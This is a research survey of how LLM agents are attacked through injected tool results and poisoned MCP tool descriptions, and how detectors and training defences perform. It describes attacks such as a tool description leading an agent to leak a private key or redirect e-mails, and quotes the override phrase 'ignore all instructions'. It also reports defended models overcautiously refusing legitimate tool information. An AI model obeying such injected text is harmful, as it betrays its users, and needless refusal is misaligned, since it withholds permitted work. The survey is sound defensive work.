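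### A probe that recognised 98.9% of tool injections

One of Fomin's results seems to contradict all this. The Llama-3.1-8B probe flagged 98.9% of InjecAgent's 1,054 cases, even though it was not trained on InjecAgent. If the probe had really learned to recognise injections in unfamiliar tool results, it would be very useful to anyone installing a connector.

However, the result depends strongly on the model. The probe on Qwen-3.5-2B flagged none of the same cases. On Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger relative of the successful model, the probe flagged 28.7% at layer 50 and 64.8% at the last layer.

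InjecAgent contains only attacks, so it can't measure false alarms, and a probe that flagged every tool call would score 100%. The training data wouldn't discourage this behaviour either, because none of Fomin's datasets contains benign tool calls. The five purely benign datasets hold e-mails, general instructions and prompts, and InjecAgent is the only dataset built from tool calls. When Fomin left InjecAgent out of training, the probe had never seen a tool call of any kind.

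A plausible explanation is that the probe reacted to the format. An InjecAgent case includes tool definitions, a call and a returned record, which look unlike anything else in the collection. A linear probe divides activations with a single boundary, so unfamiliar inputs that look alike may well fall almost entirely on one side of it. That would be the "attack" side on Llama-3.1-8B and the "clean" side on Qwen-3.5-2B. Detection on InjecAgent fell by 34.4 points in the experiment that removed the 16 source-identifying directions, which is consistent with this explanation.

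This doesn't prove that the Llama probe ignored the injections. Testing that would require running it on the same tool calls with the injected text removed. Kale and Vishwanath trained their probes on both clean and injected tool results, and the probes still flagged a median of 82% of successful attacks in new applications. So a probe can learn more than the format when its training data includes both kinds of result.

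A low false positive rate on ordinary text does not show that a detector will have a low rate on tool results. Liu found that ProtectAI's classifier flagged 1.2% of business e-mails and 0.5% of web pages, but 30.1% of clean AgentDojo results and 66.9% of clean τ-bench results.

*Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, a comparison Mozilla.ai published in November 2025, found PIGuard effective against indirect injection, but its test data had a similar mismatch. The injected examples were e-mails and tables from BIPIA, while the clean examples were ordinary prompts from another dataset, so a detector could separate the two groups by format alone. PIGuard's training data also included BIPIA inputs. Another detector in the comparison, Sentinel, caught 82% of the injections in e-mails but only 2% of those in tables.

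### Leaving out a surface

Connectors can return images as well as text, and some agents operate websites by looking at screenshots. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tested whether a probe trained on injections on some surfaces can recognise them on another. They used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reads both text and images, and 80 recorded web tasks from the Mind2Web benchmark. The model replayed each task with the correct previous actions supplied. One step in each task contained an injection, either in a tool result, in the text outline of the page's structure, or as a visible banner on the screenshot.

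Li and colleagues trained one probe for each surface and then repeated the experiment with that surface left out, training on the other two.

| Surface tested | AUC, trained on that surface | AUC, surface left out | 95% interval when left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool results | 0.771 | 0.752 | 0.616–0.887 |
| Page structure | 0.705 | 0.592 | 0.478–0.717 |
| Screenshots | 0.998 | 0.512 | 0.399–0.618 |

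The headline figure of 0.998 applies only to banners in screenshots, where performance fell to chance when the probe was trained on the two text surfaces instead. The AUC for tool results hardly changed, but it was already mediocre. The intervals are wide because the test set had only 20 tasks, and so only 20 injected steps per surface. They rule out good transfer from text to screenshots, but for page structure they allow anything from chance performance to no loss at all. The labels also record only whether an injection was present, not whether the model followed it.

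Li and colleagues then checked what the probes were detecting. They built a classifier that uses none of a step's content, only the step's number, the task length, the prompt length, and the difference in length between the prompt and its clean version. It reached an AUC of 1.000 on both text surfaces, well above the probes, which use 107,520 numbers per step.

This perfect score follows from how the test was built. A clean step has the same number of tokens as its clean version, and every text injection adds tokens, so any small positive threshold separates the two groups. A real application couldn't use the control as a detector, because it would have no clean copy of an incoming invoice to compare with. The control passes the test by measuring only added tokens, so a good score from a probe doesn't prove that the probe recognises injections. A further check compared injections with harmless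 text of roughly the same length, and the probes for tool results and page structure tended to score the harmless text higher.

The screenshot probe needed a different control because a banner adds almost nothing to the length of the prompt. Li and colleagues replaced the attack with a gibberish banner of the same size, position, colour and font. The probe separated gibberish banners from clean screenshots with the same AUC of 0.998, but could not separate them from real attacks (AUC 0.489). When the banner contained a harmless interface instruction, the AUC against real attacks was 0.718, so the probe may have picked up some of the meaning, though the test used only five such instructions. Most of the headline result seems to come from the presence of on-screen text that looks like an attack banner.

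### Better training data and newer detectors

Advocates of detectors don't usually claim that one will stop every attack. *LlamaFirewall* (2025), which presents Meta's security toolkit for agents, describes its guardrails as a final layer of defence. An imperfect layer can still help. If an agent follows 10% of the injections it reads and a detector first removes 70% of all injections, at most 3% succeed, provided the detector is no worse at catching the injections that fool the agent. Adaptive attackers look for injections that both evade the detector and fool the agent, and those in Nasr and colleagues' study beat three of four detectors more than 90% of the time. But a small classifier needs little compute, works with any model, and still stops attackers who reuse known wording.

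Meta's own figures for Prompt Guard 2 are much better than those from outside tests. *Cybersecurity for Agents*, a news summary of the LlamaFirewall release, reports that Prompt Guard 2 caught 97.5% of the attacks in a private dataset at a 1% false positive rate. On AgentDojo, 3.3% of attacks succeeded with Prompt Guard 2 in place and 13.7% with ProtectAI's detector. Liu measured detection rates of 69.4% on AgentDojo and 10.4% on BIPIA, also at a 1% false positive rate. A developer can't tell from the private dataset which of these figures is closest to what they would get on a new connector.

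Selecting training data more carefully can improve transfer considerably. In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) argue that a general-purpose detector has to handle both chat messages and the structured requests that applications send to a model. Chat messages are almost always free of injections, since users have little reason to attack themselves, so the main risk is false alarms. Jacob and colleagues trained their detector on 20,000 examples of both kinds and tested it on different datasets. They also varied the phrases that link the injected task to the original text between training and testing, so that the detector could not simply memorise "ignore all instructions".

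PromptShield's best detector, based on Llama 3.1 8B, caught 94.8% of injections at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 20.4% for the best earlier detector, PIGuard (tested under its old name). With the same DeBERTa base as PIGuard, PromptShield caught 43.2%, so the training recipe roughly doubled detection and the larger model roughly doubled it again. The amount of training data also mattered, since the Llama version caught only 62.0% when trained on 1,000 examples.

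PromptShield also shows that AUC can be misleading. The first version of Prompt Guard had a higher AUC than PIGuard (0.874 against 0.765) but caught fewer injections at a 1% false positive rate (12.8% against 20.4%). Even 1% may be too high for an agent that reads many results. When Jacob and colleagues lowered the false positive rate to 0.1%, PromptShield's detection rate fell to 65.3%.

These results show transfer to new datasets, not to new tools. Jacob and colleagues left function calling out of scope, and the same four basic attack strategies appear in both the training and test data. They also chose the thresholds on the test data, which they acknowledge would not be possible in a real deployment.

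The best evidence of transfer to new tools comes from Horizon-Labs' 2026 detector, a classifier with 308 million parameters. Its training data includes five public datasets with injections planted in documents and tool responses. Liu searched those five and found no text copied from AgentDojo's attack templates, InjecAgent's instructions or BIPIA's attacks. The detector still did better than the other detectors on both agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent.

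| Detector | Clean results flagged, AgentDojo | Clean results flagged, τ-bench | Injections caught, AgentDojo | Injections caught, τ-bench | Injections caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |

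The clean-result columns use each detector's default threshold, and the injection columns use a 1% false positive rate. Wolf Defender, another 2026 detector, also did well on both agent benchmarks, but its training data is not public and its developers had evaluated it on attacks derived from AgentDojo, so the Horizon-Labs result is more convincing. The two benchmarks have different tools and formats, so the Horizon-Labs detector seems to have learned something about tool results in general.

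Liu's test was limited because it used fixed attacks, and the thresholds were chosen on the same clean results used for testing. Horizon-Labs missed most of the injections in BIPIA, whose e-mails, tables and code answers look less like an agent's tool results. Nearly every detector also missed injected instructions to do a harmless but unrelated task.

A detector's false alarm rate on new data is easier to predict than its detection rate. Detectors that flagged many clean results on AgentDojo generally did so on τ-bench too, with a rank correlation of 0.67, whereas their detection rates showed no reliable correlation. The owner of the invoicing connector can run a detector over a few hundred genuine invoices to check for false alarms and see whether it throws away legitimate payment instructions. Measuring how many attacks it would catch requires invoices containing injections, and the result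 would hold only for the kinds of attack included.

Some attacks contain nothing that looks like an instruction. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) presents 90 test cases in which planted content interferes with the user's task rather than replacing it. A defence that detects and removes injections cut the success rate to 2.4% for attacks on the task's objective. It was less effective against attacks that altered what the agent observed (9.5%) or what it believed about the state of the task (12.1%). A similar attack on an invoice would put a false account number in the account number field. The detector would find nothing unusual, and the firm could catch the error only by checking the number against its supplier records.

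## Models trained to ignore injected instructions

A developer can train the agent's model to ignore instructions hidden in tool results, instead of screening those results with a detector. The developer marks untrusted text as data and trains the model to follow only instructions outside that text. When the user adds an invoicing connector, the application only has to tell the model that the new tools' results are untrusted. Models trained this way have resisted fixed-wording injections from unfamiliar tools quite well, but attackers who adapt their wording still defeat some of these models most of the time.

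### How the training works

*StruQ* (2024) introduced structured queries, in which a front-end program keeps the user's prompt and the data in separate parts of the model's input. The model learns to answer them through a modified form of instruction tuning (training on example requests and answers). *SecAlign* (2024) instead trains the model on pairs of answers to prefer the one that ignores the injection. *SecAlign* left agents as a possible future use, so the evidence about tools comes from later work.

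Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, adapted the recipe for agents. Untrusted text goes into its own message role, `input`, alongside the system and user roles. Chen and colleagues build the training examples from a public collection of ordinary text tasks:

1. They take a request and its data, such as a request for a recipe and the dish name "Omelette".
2. They insert a request from another example into the data, such as a question about the origins of yoga.
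3. They have the model, as it was before this training, answer the user's request without the insertion. The recipe becomes the preferred answer, y⁺.
4. They have the same model answer the inserted request by itself. That becomes the rejected answer, y⁻.

Training then minimises the loss

L = −log σ( β [ log (π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log (π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

where x is the whole input including the insertion, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the original model gave it. The constant β sets how sharply the loss responds. The loss falls when the recipe gains probability, relative to the original model, and the answer about yoga loses it.

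SecAlign's training examples always put the injected instruction at the end of the data, and Chen and colleagues found that the model learned to ignore the last instruction in its input, whoever wrote it. At the start of an agent task there is no tool result yet, so the last instruction is the user's own request, and the model could ignore it and return an empty answer. After training with SecAlign's recipe, Llama-3.3-70B completed only 6.2% of AgentDojo's benign tasks, down from 59.8%. Its attack success rate was 0%, but that is weak evidence of resistance to injection, because an agent that does nothing can't be hijacked.

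Meta-SecAlign puts the inserted request at the beginning of the data in 45% of examples and at the end in another 45%. The remaining 10% imitate a finished exchange followed by a new request. It also takes both answers from the model being trained, whereas SecAlign used answers from an older model. Among models trained on self-generated answers, varying the position of the request raised benign utility on AgentDojo from 15.5% to 84.5%.

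### Learning a role or learning a pattern

These training examples don't include tools, schemas or agents. If the model has learned that text in the `input` role is never an instruction, it should ignore instructions in an e-mail, an invoice or a future tool's output equally well. That is the main reason to expect this defence to transfer to new connectors.

This training works only if the application assigns the roles correctly, which Chen and colleagues assume. A result from `get_invoice` is easy to classify, but tool definitions usually go into the system message, whose instructions the model has learned to obey. The training therefore offers no obvious protection against a malicious description of `pay_invoice`.

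A deeper objection is that models may not reliably recognise roles. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, distinguish two ways a model might resist an injection. It might recognise that the text came from a tool, whatever its wording, or it might have memorised what attacks look like, in which case a new attack could get through.

To measure role perception, Ye and colleagues trained a probe on passages of web text. Each passage appeared five times, marked in turn as system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool text, so the probe could learn only how the markers affect the model's activations. They then marked user messages from 200 real conversations as tool results. The style of these messages affected the probe's output more than the marker did. In four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, the probe still gave the user role an average probability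 of 76% to 88%, and never gave the tool role more than 20%.

Ye and colleagues also linked this confusion to behaviour. An agent summarised web pages that all contained the same command to upload a secret file, with the surrounding text varied across 212 templates. When the researchers sorted 1,000 attempts by how strongly the model represented the command as the user's own, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the lowest group and 70% in the highest. This is a correlation, since the surrounding text could have affected compliance in other ways too. A second experiment comes closer to showing a cause. Attacks that used fake reasoning in the model's own style succeeded 61% of the time, but only 10% when another model had rephrased the same argument without that style.

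These are good reasons to doubt that a marker alone protects an agent. They don't show that SecAlign's training fails, because none of the four models had received it. Ye and colleagues suggest using their probes to evaluate defences. Running a probe on a model before and after Meta-SecAlign would show whether the training changes how the model represents tool results or only teaches it to reject certain patterns.

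Two behavioural tests suggest that Meta-SecAlign learns more than where injections tend to appear. Chen and colleagues blended two to ten injections into each of about 11,000 news articles, although the training examples had them only at the beginning or end. The training reduced attack success on Llama-3.3-70B from 52.9% to 0.0%. They also asked the model to paraphrase commands without carrying them out, a test it would have failed if it had merely learned to skip anything resembling a command. The trained model did this correctly 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the original model.

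The format of a tool's output still affects how often injections succeed. Mou and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when tools returned free text than when they returned JSON or YAML. They suggest that labelled fields partly separate data from instructions. If so, the free-text note on an invoice would be the riskiest part of the result.

### Trained on text, tested on tools

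Meta-SecAlign's text-only training carried over well to agent benchmarks. On Llama-3.3-70B, attack success fell from 53.8% to 0.5% on InjecAgent and from 14.7% to 1.9% on AgentDojo. On WASP, a web navigation benchmark, the share of runs in which the agent began following the attacker's instructions fell from 20.2% to 1.2%. Three other models, with 4 to 109 billion parameters, also improved on both InjecAgent and AgentDojo. All these tests used fixed attacks.

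Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, use similar text tasks, about 19,000 of them, but give the model feedback on each token instead of on the whole answer. Their reason is that a model often does both tasks. It might write the recipe and then add a paragraph about yoga, and such an answer fits neither y⁺ nor y⁻. In SecOPD, the model in training answers an input that contains an injection. The original model then scores the same answer as if it had received the clean input, and each token zₜ gets the value

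Aₜ = log π₀(zₜ | clean input, earlier tokens) − log π(zₜ | injected input, earlier tokens)

A token in the recipe is about as likely with or without the injection, so training barely changes its probability. The first words about yoga are unlikely without the injection, so they get a strongly negative value and training makes them less likely.

SecOPD cut attack success on AgentDojo from 26.7% to 4.7% for Qwen3.6-27B, and Meta-SecAlign reached 5.5% on the same model. SecOPD allowed about 45 successful attacks and Meta-SecAlign about 52, out of 949 runs each, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Chen and colleagues had measured 2.2% for Meta-SecAlign on this model, so the two measurements of Meta-SecAlign differ by more than the gap between the two methods. Both methods therefore appear to transfer from text to AgentDojo's tools about equally well against a fixed attack.

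### Trained on some tools, tested on others

Other researchers train models directly on tool use, which gives them practice with realistic tool results, but the defence may work less well with tools they didn't practise on. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents RETA, which trains a model to reason before each tool call about whether the call follows from the user's request. The training rewards the model for completing the user's task, for not completing the attacker's, and for reasoning soundly about the difference.

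In RETA's training, a second model generates the attacks. It earns a reward for successful injections and an extra reward for using a strategy that earlier injections did not. He et al. added the extra reward after a pilot experiment in which the attacking model had settled on two templates. A defender trained on those attacks did worse against one unfamiliar family of attacks, whose success rate rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. Memorising the training attacks would produce this kind of failure.

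RETA's training tasks come from AgentDyn's three suites, which cover shopping, GitHub and daily life. He et al. tested it on two benchmarks with different tools and interfaces. On Qwen3-4B, RETA reduced attack success from 58.6% to 9.1% on Agent Security Bench and from 55.4% to 0.1% on InjecAgent. When they applied Meta-SecAlign to the same model, the rates were 16.2% and 4.2%. The absolute figures depend heavily on the test set-up, since Chen et al. measured only 3.3% on InjecAgent for the same model without a defence. Comparisons within one study are therefore safer than comparisons between studies.

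Mou and colleagues' ToolHazard reports more modest results. Training on its simulated environments cut the attack success rate on Qwen3-8B from 36.1% to 18.1% in held-out environments and from 29.2% to 18.3% on AgentDojo. For Qwen3-4B, the rate fell from 25.1% to 22.8% in the held-out environments and from 14.2% to 7.2% on AgentDojo. AgentDojo is the more independent test, since ToolHazard's training and test environments come from the same generator. Mou and colleagues also report that the trained models resist attack strategies that were not used in training.

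*RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) has the model produce its own training environments. The model creates a small simulated world with working tools, a user request and a check for success, then solves the task. In a separate step, without access to the user's request, it writes injections for some of the tool results. A copy of the model then learns to make the same predictions on the injected results as the original made on the clean ones.

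RAISED's training did not use the AgentDojo or AgentDyn tools, but the defence transferred well to both. For Gemma-4-12B, attack success fell from 39.5% to 1.0% on AgentDojo and from 53.4% to 1.6% on AgentDyn. For Nemotron-3-Nano, it fell from 11.7% to 0.5% on AgentDojo and from 17.6% to 1.9% on AgentDyn. RAISED seems the closest match to the situation of someone installing a connector, because its training tools were made up and its test tools came from other people, although its attacks were also fixed in advance.

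### ReDiR on eight unseen tool domains

*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) has the cleanest separation between training tools and test tools, but its main threat is a malicious user rather than prompt injection. The user splits a harmful goal, such as deleting a company's files, into several requests that look harmless on their own. The paper's defence, ReDiR, keeps the model's own weights fixed and adds an encoder that condenses the conversation into eight vectors before each action. These vectors steer the model towards stopping once the harmful goal becomes apparent.

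Dai and colleagues trained the encoder on 55 file-system tasks. They then tested it, with no further changes, on 295 tasks in eight other domains, including Notion, PostgreSQL, GitLab and online shops. They also ran it on AgentDojo, where the instructions do arrive as injections in tool results.

| Model | Harmful requests in eight new domains, undefended | With ReDiR | AgentDojo injections, undefended | With ReDiR |
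|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.0% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 13.1% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 41.0% | 0.0% | 17.1% | 11.8% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 63.4% | 6.8% | 4.1% | 3.5% |

Dai and colleagues found that ReDiR made no unnecessary refusals in 50 benign tasks, 30 of which used tools outside the file system, so its success in the new domains didn't come from refusing everything. A defence trained on one set of tools can therefore recognise harmful goals when it meets others with quite different schemas.

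That doesn't mean a model can learn to ignore injected instructions in the same way. Deleting a company's files is harmful whoever asks for it, and it looks much the same in a terminal as in a database. Paying an invoice is an ordinary action, so an injected payment is wrong only because the user didn't request it. The much smaller improvement on AgentDojo fits this explanation, but AgentDojo changes both the tools and the threat, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of either.

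### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Peng and colleagues show that a fixed attack can reveal little about a defence. They ran an adaptive attack called PISmith on SEP, a benchmark of text tasks with instructions inserted into the data. PISmith trains a separate attacking model against each defended model and gives it ten attempts per example.

| Training of Qwen3.6-27B | AgentDojo, fixed attack | SEP, PISmith |
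|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 97.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 5.5% | 94.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with one score per answer | 0.7% | 61.2% |
| SecOPD | 4.7% | 9.0% |

Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD have similar AgentDojo scores, but PISmith succeeded about ten times as often against Meta-SecAlign. It also succeeded in most cases against the model with the best AgentDojo score. SecOPD's 9.0% against PISmith is evidence of resistance to adaptive wording, and its 4.7% on AgentDojo is evidence of transfer to tools. Peng and colleagues ran PISmith only on text, so they did not test adaptive wording and transfer to tools together.

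Chen and colleagues also limited their adaptive test to text. They used GCG, an attack that uses the model's gradients to search for an effective suffix and so requires access to its weights. It succeeded 47.1% of the time against the 70B version of Meta-SecAlign, compared with 98.1% before training. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks succeeded almost every time against Meta-SecAlign on AgentDojo's tools, which it had not been trained on.

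He et al. tested RETA against adaptive attacks in an environment with new tools. RETA's training used AgentDyn, and they ran six adaptive attacks, including PISmith, on AgentDojo. On Qwen3-4B, the average attack success rate was 32.1% without a defence, 12.5% with Meta-SecAlign and 2.9% with RETA. The strongest of the six attacks reached 7.5% against RETA.

That is the best published result of this kind among the models here, but it rests on only 40 cases per model. A rate of 7.5% is three successful attacks, which is consistent with a true rate as high as 20%. The attackers may also have been weaker than those in Nasr et al., although the models differ too. He et al. ran only fixed attacks on Agent Security Bench and InjecAgent, so the 9.1% and 0.1% rates don't measure resistance to adaptive attacks.

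Better recognition of attacks would not prevent some of RETA's remaining failures. In several cases, the model labelled an instruction as untrusted in its reasoning and then called the tool that carried it out. He et al. attribute this to RETA's rewards, which score the finished task and do not check whether each call agrees with the reasoning before it.

### Unfinished tasks

This training usually lowers task performance only slightly on average, but the drop varies with the model and the training recipe. The table gives results on AgentDojo with fixed attacks. The Gemma results for Meta-SecAlign come from Dhouib and colleagues, who call it SecAlign++.

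| Training and model | Benign utility before | Benign utility after | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign, Llama-3.3-70B | 59.8% | 84.5% | 1.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign, Qwen3.6-27B | 89.7% | 87.6% | 2.2% |
| Meta-SecAlign, Gemma-4-12B | 84.5% | 77.3% | 1.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, Qwen3.6-27B | 92.8% | 82.5% | 0.7% |
| SecOPD, Qwen3.6-27B | 92.8% | 90.7% | 4.7% |
| RETA, Qwen3-4B | 61.9% | 60.8% | 2.9% |
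| RAISED, Gemma-4-12B | 84.5% | 83.5% | 1.0% |

The large gain for Llama-3.3-70B is an exception. The original model often failed to produce a usable tool call or repeated the same calls, and the training happened to fix this. Chen and colleagues don't know why, and it didn't happen with the other models they tested.

Dhouib and colleagues found a more typical problem when they asked an agent to change a password and one of its tools returned the verification code it needed. The original model used the code and finished the task, but the defended model stopped and asked the user for the code, despite instructions to work without help. Its training had repeatedly penalised following directions in tool results and included few examples where following them was right.

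Some tasks require a model to act on guidance in a tool result, as an invoicing assistant would have to with almost every invoice. RAISED addresses this by steering the model towards inventing such tasks. On AgentDyn, where tool results often contain guidance of this kind, Gemma's benign utility was 61.7% before training, 60.0% with RAISED and 45.6% with Meta-SecAlign.

RETA sometimes improves security but reduces task completion. Under adaptive attack, Qwen3-4B blocked more attacks with RETA than with Meta-SecAlign, but completed 55.8% of the users' tasks rather than 69.2%. He et al. found cases in which the model refused to use any information from a tool result, including values the user's task required. A model trained with RETA also writes out its reasoning before each call, which makes the agent slower and more expensive to run.

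### Commercial models on different surfaces

Most people who install a connector use a commercial model they can't retrain, so they depend on its developer's training. Chen and colleagues ran their benchmarks on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. They delivered the untrusted text as a tool result so that the developers' own defences would apply.

| Surface | Benchmark | GPT-5, attack success | Gemini 3 Pro, attack success |
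|---|---|---|---|
| Tool results | AgentDojo | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Tool results | InjecAgent | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Web pages | WASP, attack completed | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Data in text tasks | AlpacaFarm | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Data in text tasks | SEP | 52.6% | 74.6% |

Both models resisted nearly all attacks on tool calls and web navigation but followed most of the injections in SEP. The type of task can't fully explain the difference, because AlpacaFarm also uses text tasks and both models did well on it. SEP's injections tend to ask for something harmless, such as an extra sentence, so training a model to avoid dangerous actions would do little to make it resist them. If that is what happened, these models' responses may depend more on what a request asks for than on where it comes from, and they would be less likely to reject an injected request that looks routine.

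The results don't cover coding agents, live connectors or computer use through screenshots. They also don't show that the models can handle unfamiliar tools, because AgentDojo and InjecAgent have been public since 2024 and outsiders can't check whether the developers trained on them or something similar.

Mou and colleagues also ran GPT-5 in ToolHazard's test environments, whose tools were newly generated. Attacks succeeded 1.2% of the time with a basic wording that older benchmarks also use, and 33.4% to 59.1% of the time with five other wordings on the same tools. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 3.5% with the basic wording and 23.1% to 63.2% with the others. The tools were new in every case, so their novelty alone can't explain the failures, and most of the difference came from the attack's wording.

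## Tool descriptions from servers the agent does not control

Detectors and specially trained models mostly guard against instructions in tool results. A new connector also adds tool definitions, which may be written by an unknown third party but look trustworthy because they usually sit in the system message. A poisoned description is hard to recognise by its content, since legitimate descriptions should also contain instructions on when and how to use the tool.

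### Three attacks through tool definitions

In tool poisoning, an attacker puts instructions for the model in a tool's definition, usually in the description. For example, the description of `list_invoices` might include a false rule about what the assistant must do before it handles any invoice. A defence that inspects only tool results misses this rule. There may not even be a result from the poisoned tool to inspect, because the model can follow the rule by calling a different tool.

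In a rug pull, the server first provides a harmless tool definition, then changes it after the user has approved the connector. The new text enters the context the next time the client requests the list of tools. A filter on tool results can miss the change because the results may stay the same. A single check at installation also misses it because it covered only the old text.

The third attack is cross-server interference, in which a description from one server changes how the model uses a tool from another. For example, the invoicing server's description could contain a rule about e-mail recipients that leads the assistant to call the genuine `send_email` tool with the wrong address. The mail server would then confirm that the message was sent. All the tool results would be free of injected instructions, and the list of tools called would contain only trusted ones.

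On 1 April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs published *MCP Security Notification*, which introduced the term "tool poisoning" and described all three attacks. Its researchers tested tool poisoning and cross-server interference on Cursor, a coding agent. In one experiment, the description of a tool for adding two numbers led the agent to read a private key and pass it to the server in an extra parameter. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialogue box did not show the parameter's full value. In another experiment, a malicious server's tool description diverted e-mails that the agent sent through a trusted server, although the user had named the recipient. Ten days later, the company released a scanner for poisoned and altered tool definitions, announced in *Introducing MCP-Scan*.

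### How often poisoned definitions work

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measured tool poisoning on 45 live MCP servers with 353 tools. In each test, the model received a server's real tools, one poisoned tool and an ordinary user request. The attack succeeded if the model used one of the real tools to carry out the instructions in the poisoned description. The benchmark has 1,348 cases according to the abstract, but the breakdown by attack type adds up to 1,497.

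Across 20 model settings, attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average. OpenAI's o1-mini was the most vulnerable, at 72.8%. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in fewer than 3% of cases. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and some newer ones do far better.

Wang and colleagues also took injections that benchmarks plant in tool results and put them in tool descriptions, where they almost never worked. Those injections are bare commands, and a description gives the model no occasion to carry out a command immediately. The attacks that did work were worded as rules for using tools, so a detector trained to spot bare commands in tool results would probably miss them.

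*COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh et al., 2026) covers more of the protocol. It tests 25 types of attack on nine models running in the same agent software, for 3,375 trials in all. Mean attack success was 58.3% for attacks that entered through the user's task or other material given to the model, 67.7% for attacks on the client, 62.5% for attacks through the server and its tools, and 71.4% for attacks on the network connection. These averages depend on the choice of attacks (only three target the connection), so they don't show which layer is weakest.

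COPEX shows more about which attacks a model can resist. One attack redirects the client's connection to a different endpoint. It succeeded in every trial with every model because nothing the model reads reveals it, so better training can't prevent it. Results for attacks through tool definitions varied widely between models. "Parameter poisoning", in which a description alters the values passed to a tool, never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 and always succeeded against Gemini 3.1.

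Attack names can mislead anyone comparing studies, because their meanings vary. COPEX uses "tool poisoning" for a fabricated validation result and "tool shadowing" for a malicious server registering tools that mask legitimate ones. Invariant Labs used "shadowing" for cross-server interference, which is closer to COPEX's parameter poisoning.

| Attack in COPEX | What the attacker does | Mean attack success |
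|---|---|---|
| Tool shadowing | Registers tools that mask legitimate ones | 0.7% |
| Parameter poisoning | Uses a description to alter the values passed to a tool | 43.0% |
| Dependency injection | Uses a description to induce unnecessary earlier calls | 51.9% |
| Rug pull | Changes a tool's behaviour once the agent trusts it | 56.3% |
| Configuration drift | Changes the set of tools after start-up | 76.3% |
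| Server-name squatting | Imitates a legitimate server | 94.8% |

### Does the agent framework help?

Most developers build agents with a framework, a library that connects the model to its tools. A framework handles every tool definition before the model does, so it could check them. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, November 2026) tested whether any frameworks do this. The study ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models through 11 frameworks and through OpenAI's API without a framework.

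Shaikh and Montaruli connected each agent to a benign server, with tools for files and web requests, and to a malicious one. They planted a secret in the agent's files and set up a web server to record anything sent to the attacker's address. They counted a case as vulnerable if the agent issued a call that carried out part of the attack, such as one containing that address, or if the web server received a request. Of the 9,215 cases that produced a verdict, 2,113 (22.9%) were vulnerable. The secret demonstrably reached the attacker in 255 of them. In most of the others, the agent made the harmful call but nothing left the machine, often because the tool it called was a dummy.

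The model made an enormous difference.

| Model | Vulnerable cases | Cases with a verdict | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 530 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 | 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 | 530 | 14.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 233 | 529 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 | 493 | 49.7% |

Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description. But recognising an attack doesn't always prevent it. In four of the ten cases where Claude Sonnet 5 was vulnerable, it identified the text as a prompt injection and still made the tool call.

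Most of the frameworks made little difference to attack success. Shaikh and Montaruli read their code and found that none validates tool descriptions. Eight had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, compared with 25.3% for the bare interface. The three exceptions were unintended effects of the frameworks' design. Among them, Pydantic AI (16.6%) refuses to register two tools with the same name, which blocked the 14 scenarios that reused a legitimate tool's name, and AG2 (4.6%) rarely completed the outgoing calls that the model requested.

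The third exception, smolagents, had the worst rate, 34.4%. It presents tools as Python code with documentation attached, instead of as structured definitions. Shaikh and Montaruli suggest that this bypasses safety training done on structured definitions. If they are right, a model's resistance to poisoned definitions depends partly on their format, and a low rate measured in one framework may not hold in another.

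The low attack success rates for the best models also need some caution. All 45 scenarios derive from published techniques, so similar attacks may have been in a model's training data. The attacks were fixed, so the results don't show how a model would handle an attacker who rewrites the description until something works. Each conversation had a single user request, and rug pulls have no separate rate. Eight successes in 530 cases is still very good evidence that a model can resist familiar poisoning through tools it has just been given.

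In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. They tested seven finished applications, such as Claude Desktop and Cursor, but used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in all but one, so their results can't show how much models differ. The applications also have approval dialogues and other features that a bare framework lacks. Even so, five of the seven had no static validation of tool definitions, and some approval dialogues showed a suspicious value only if the user scrolled sideways.

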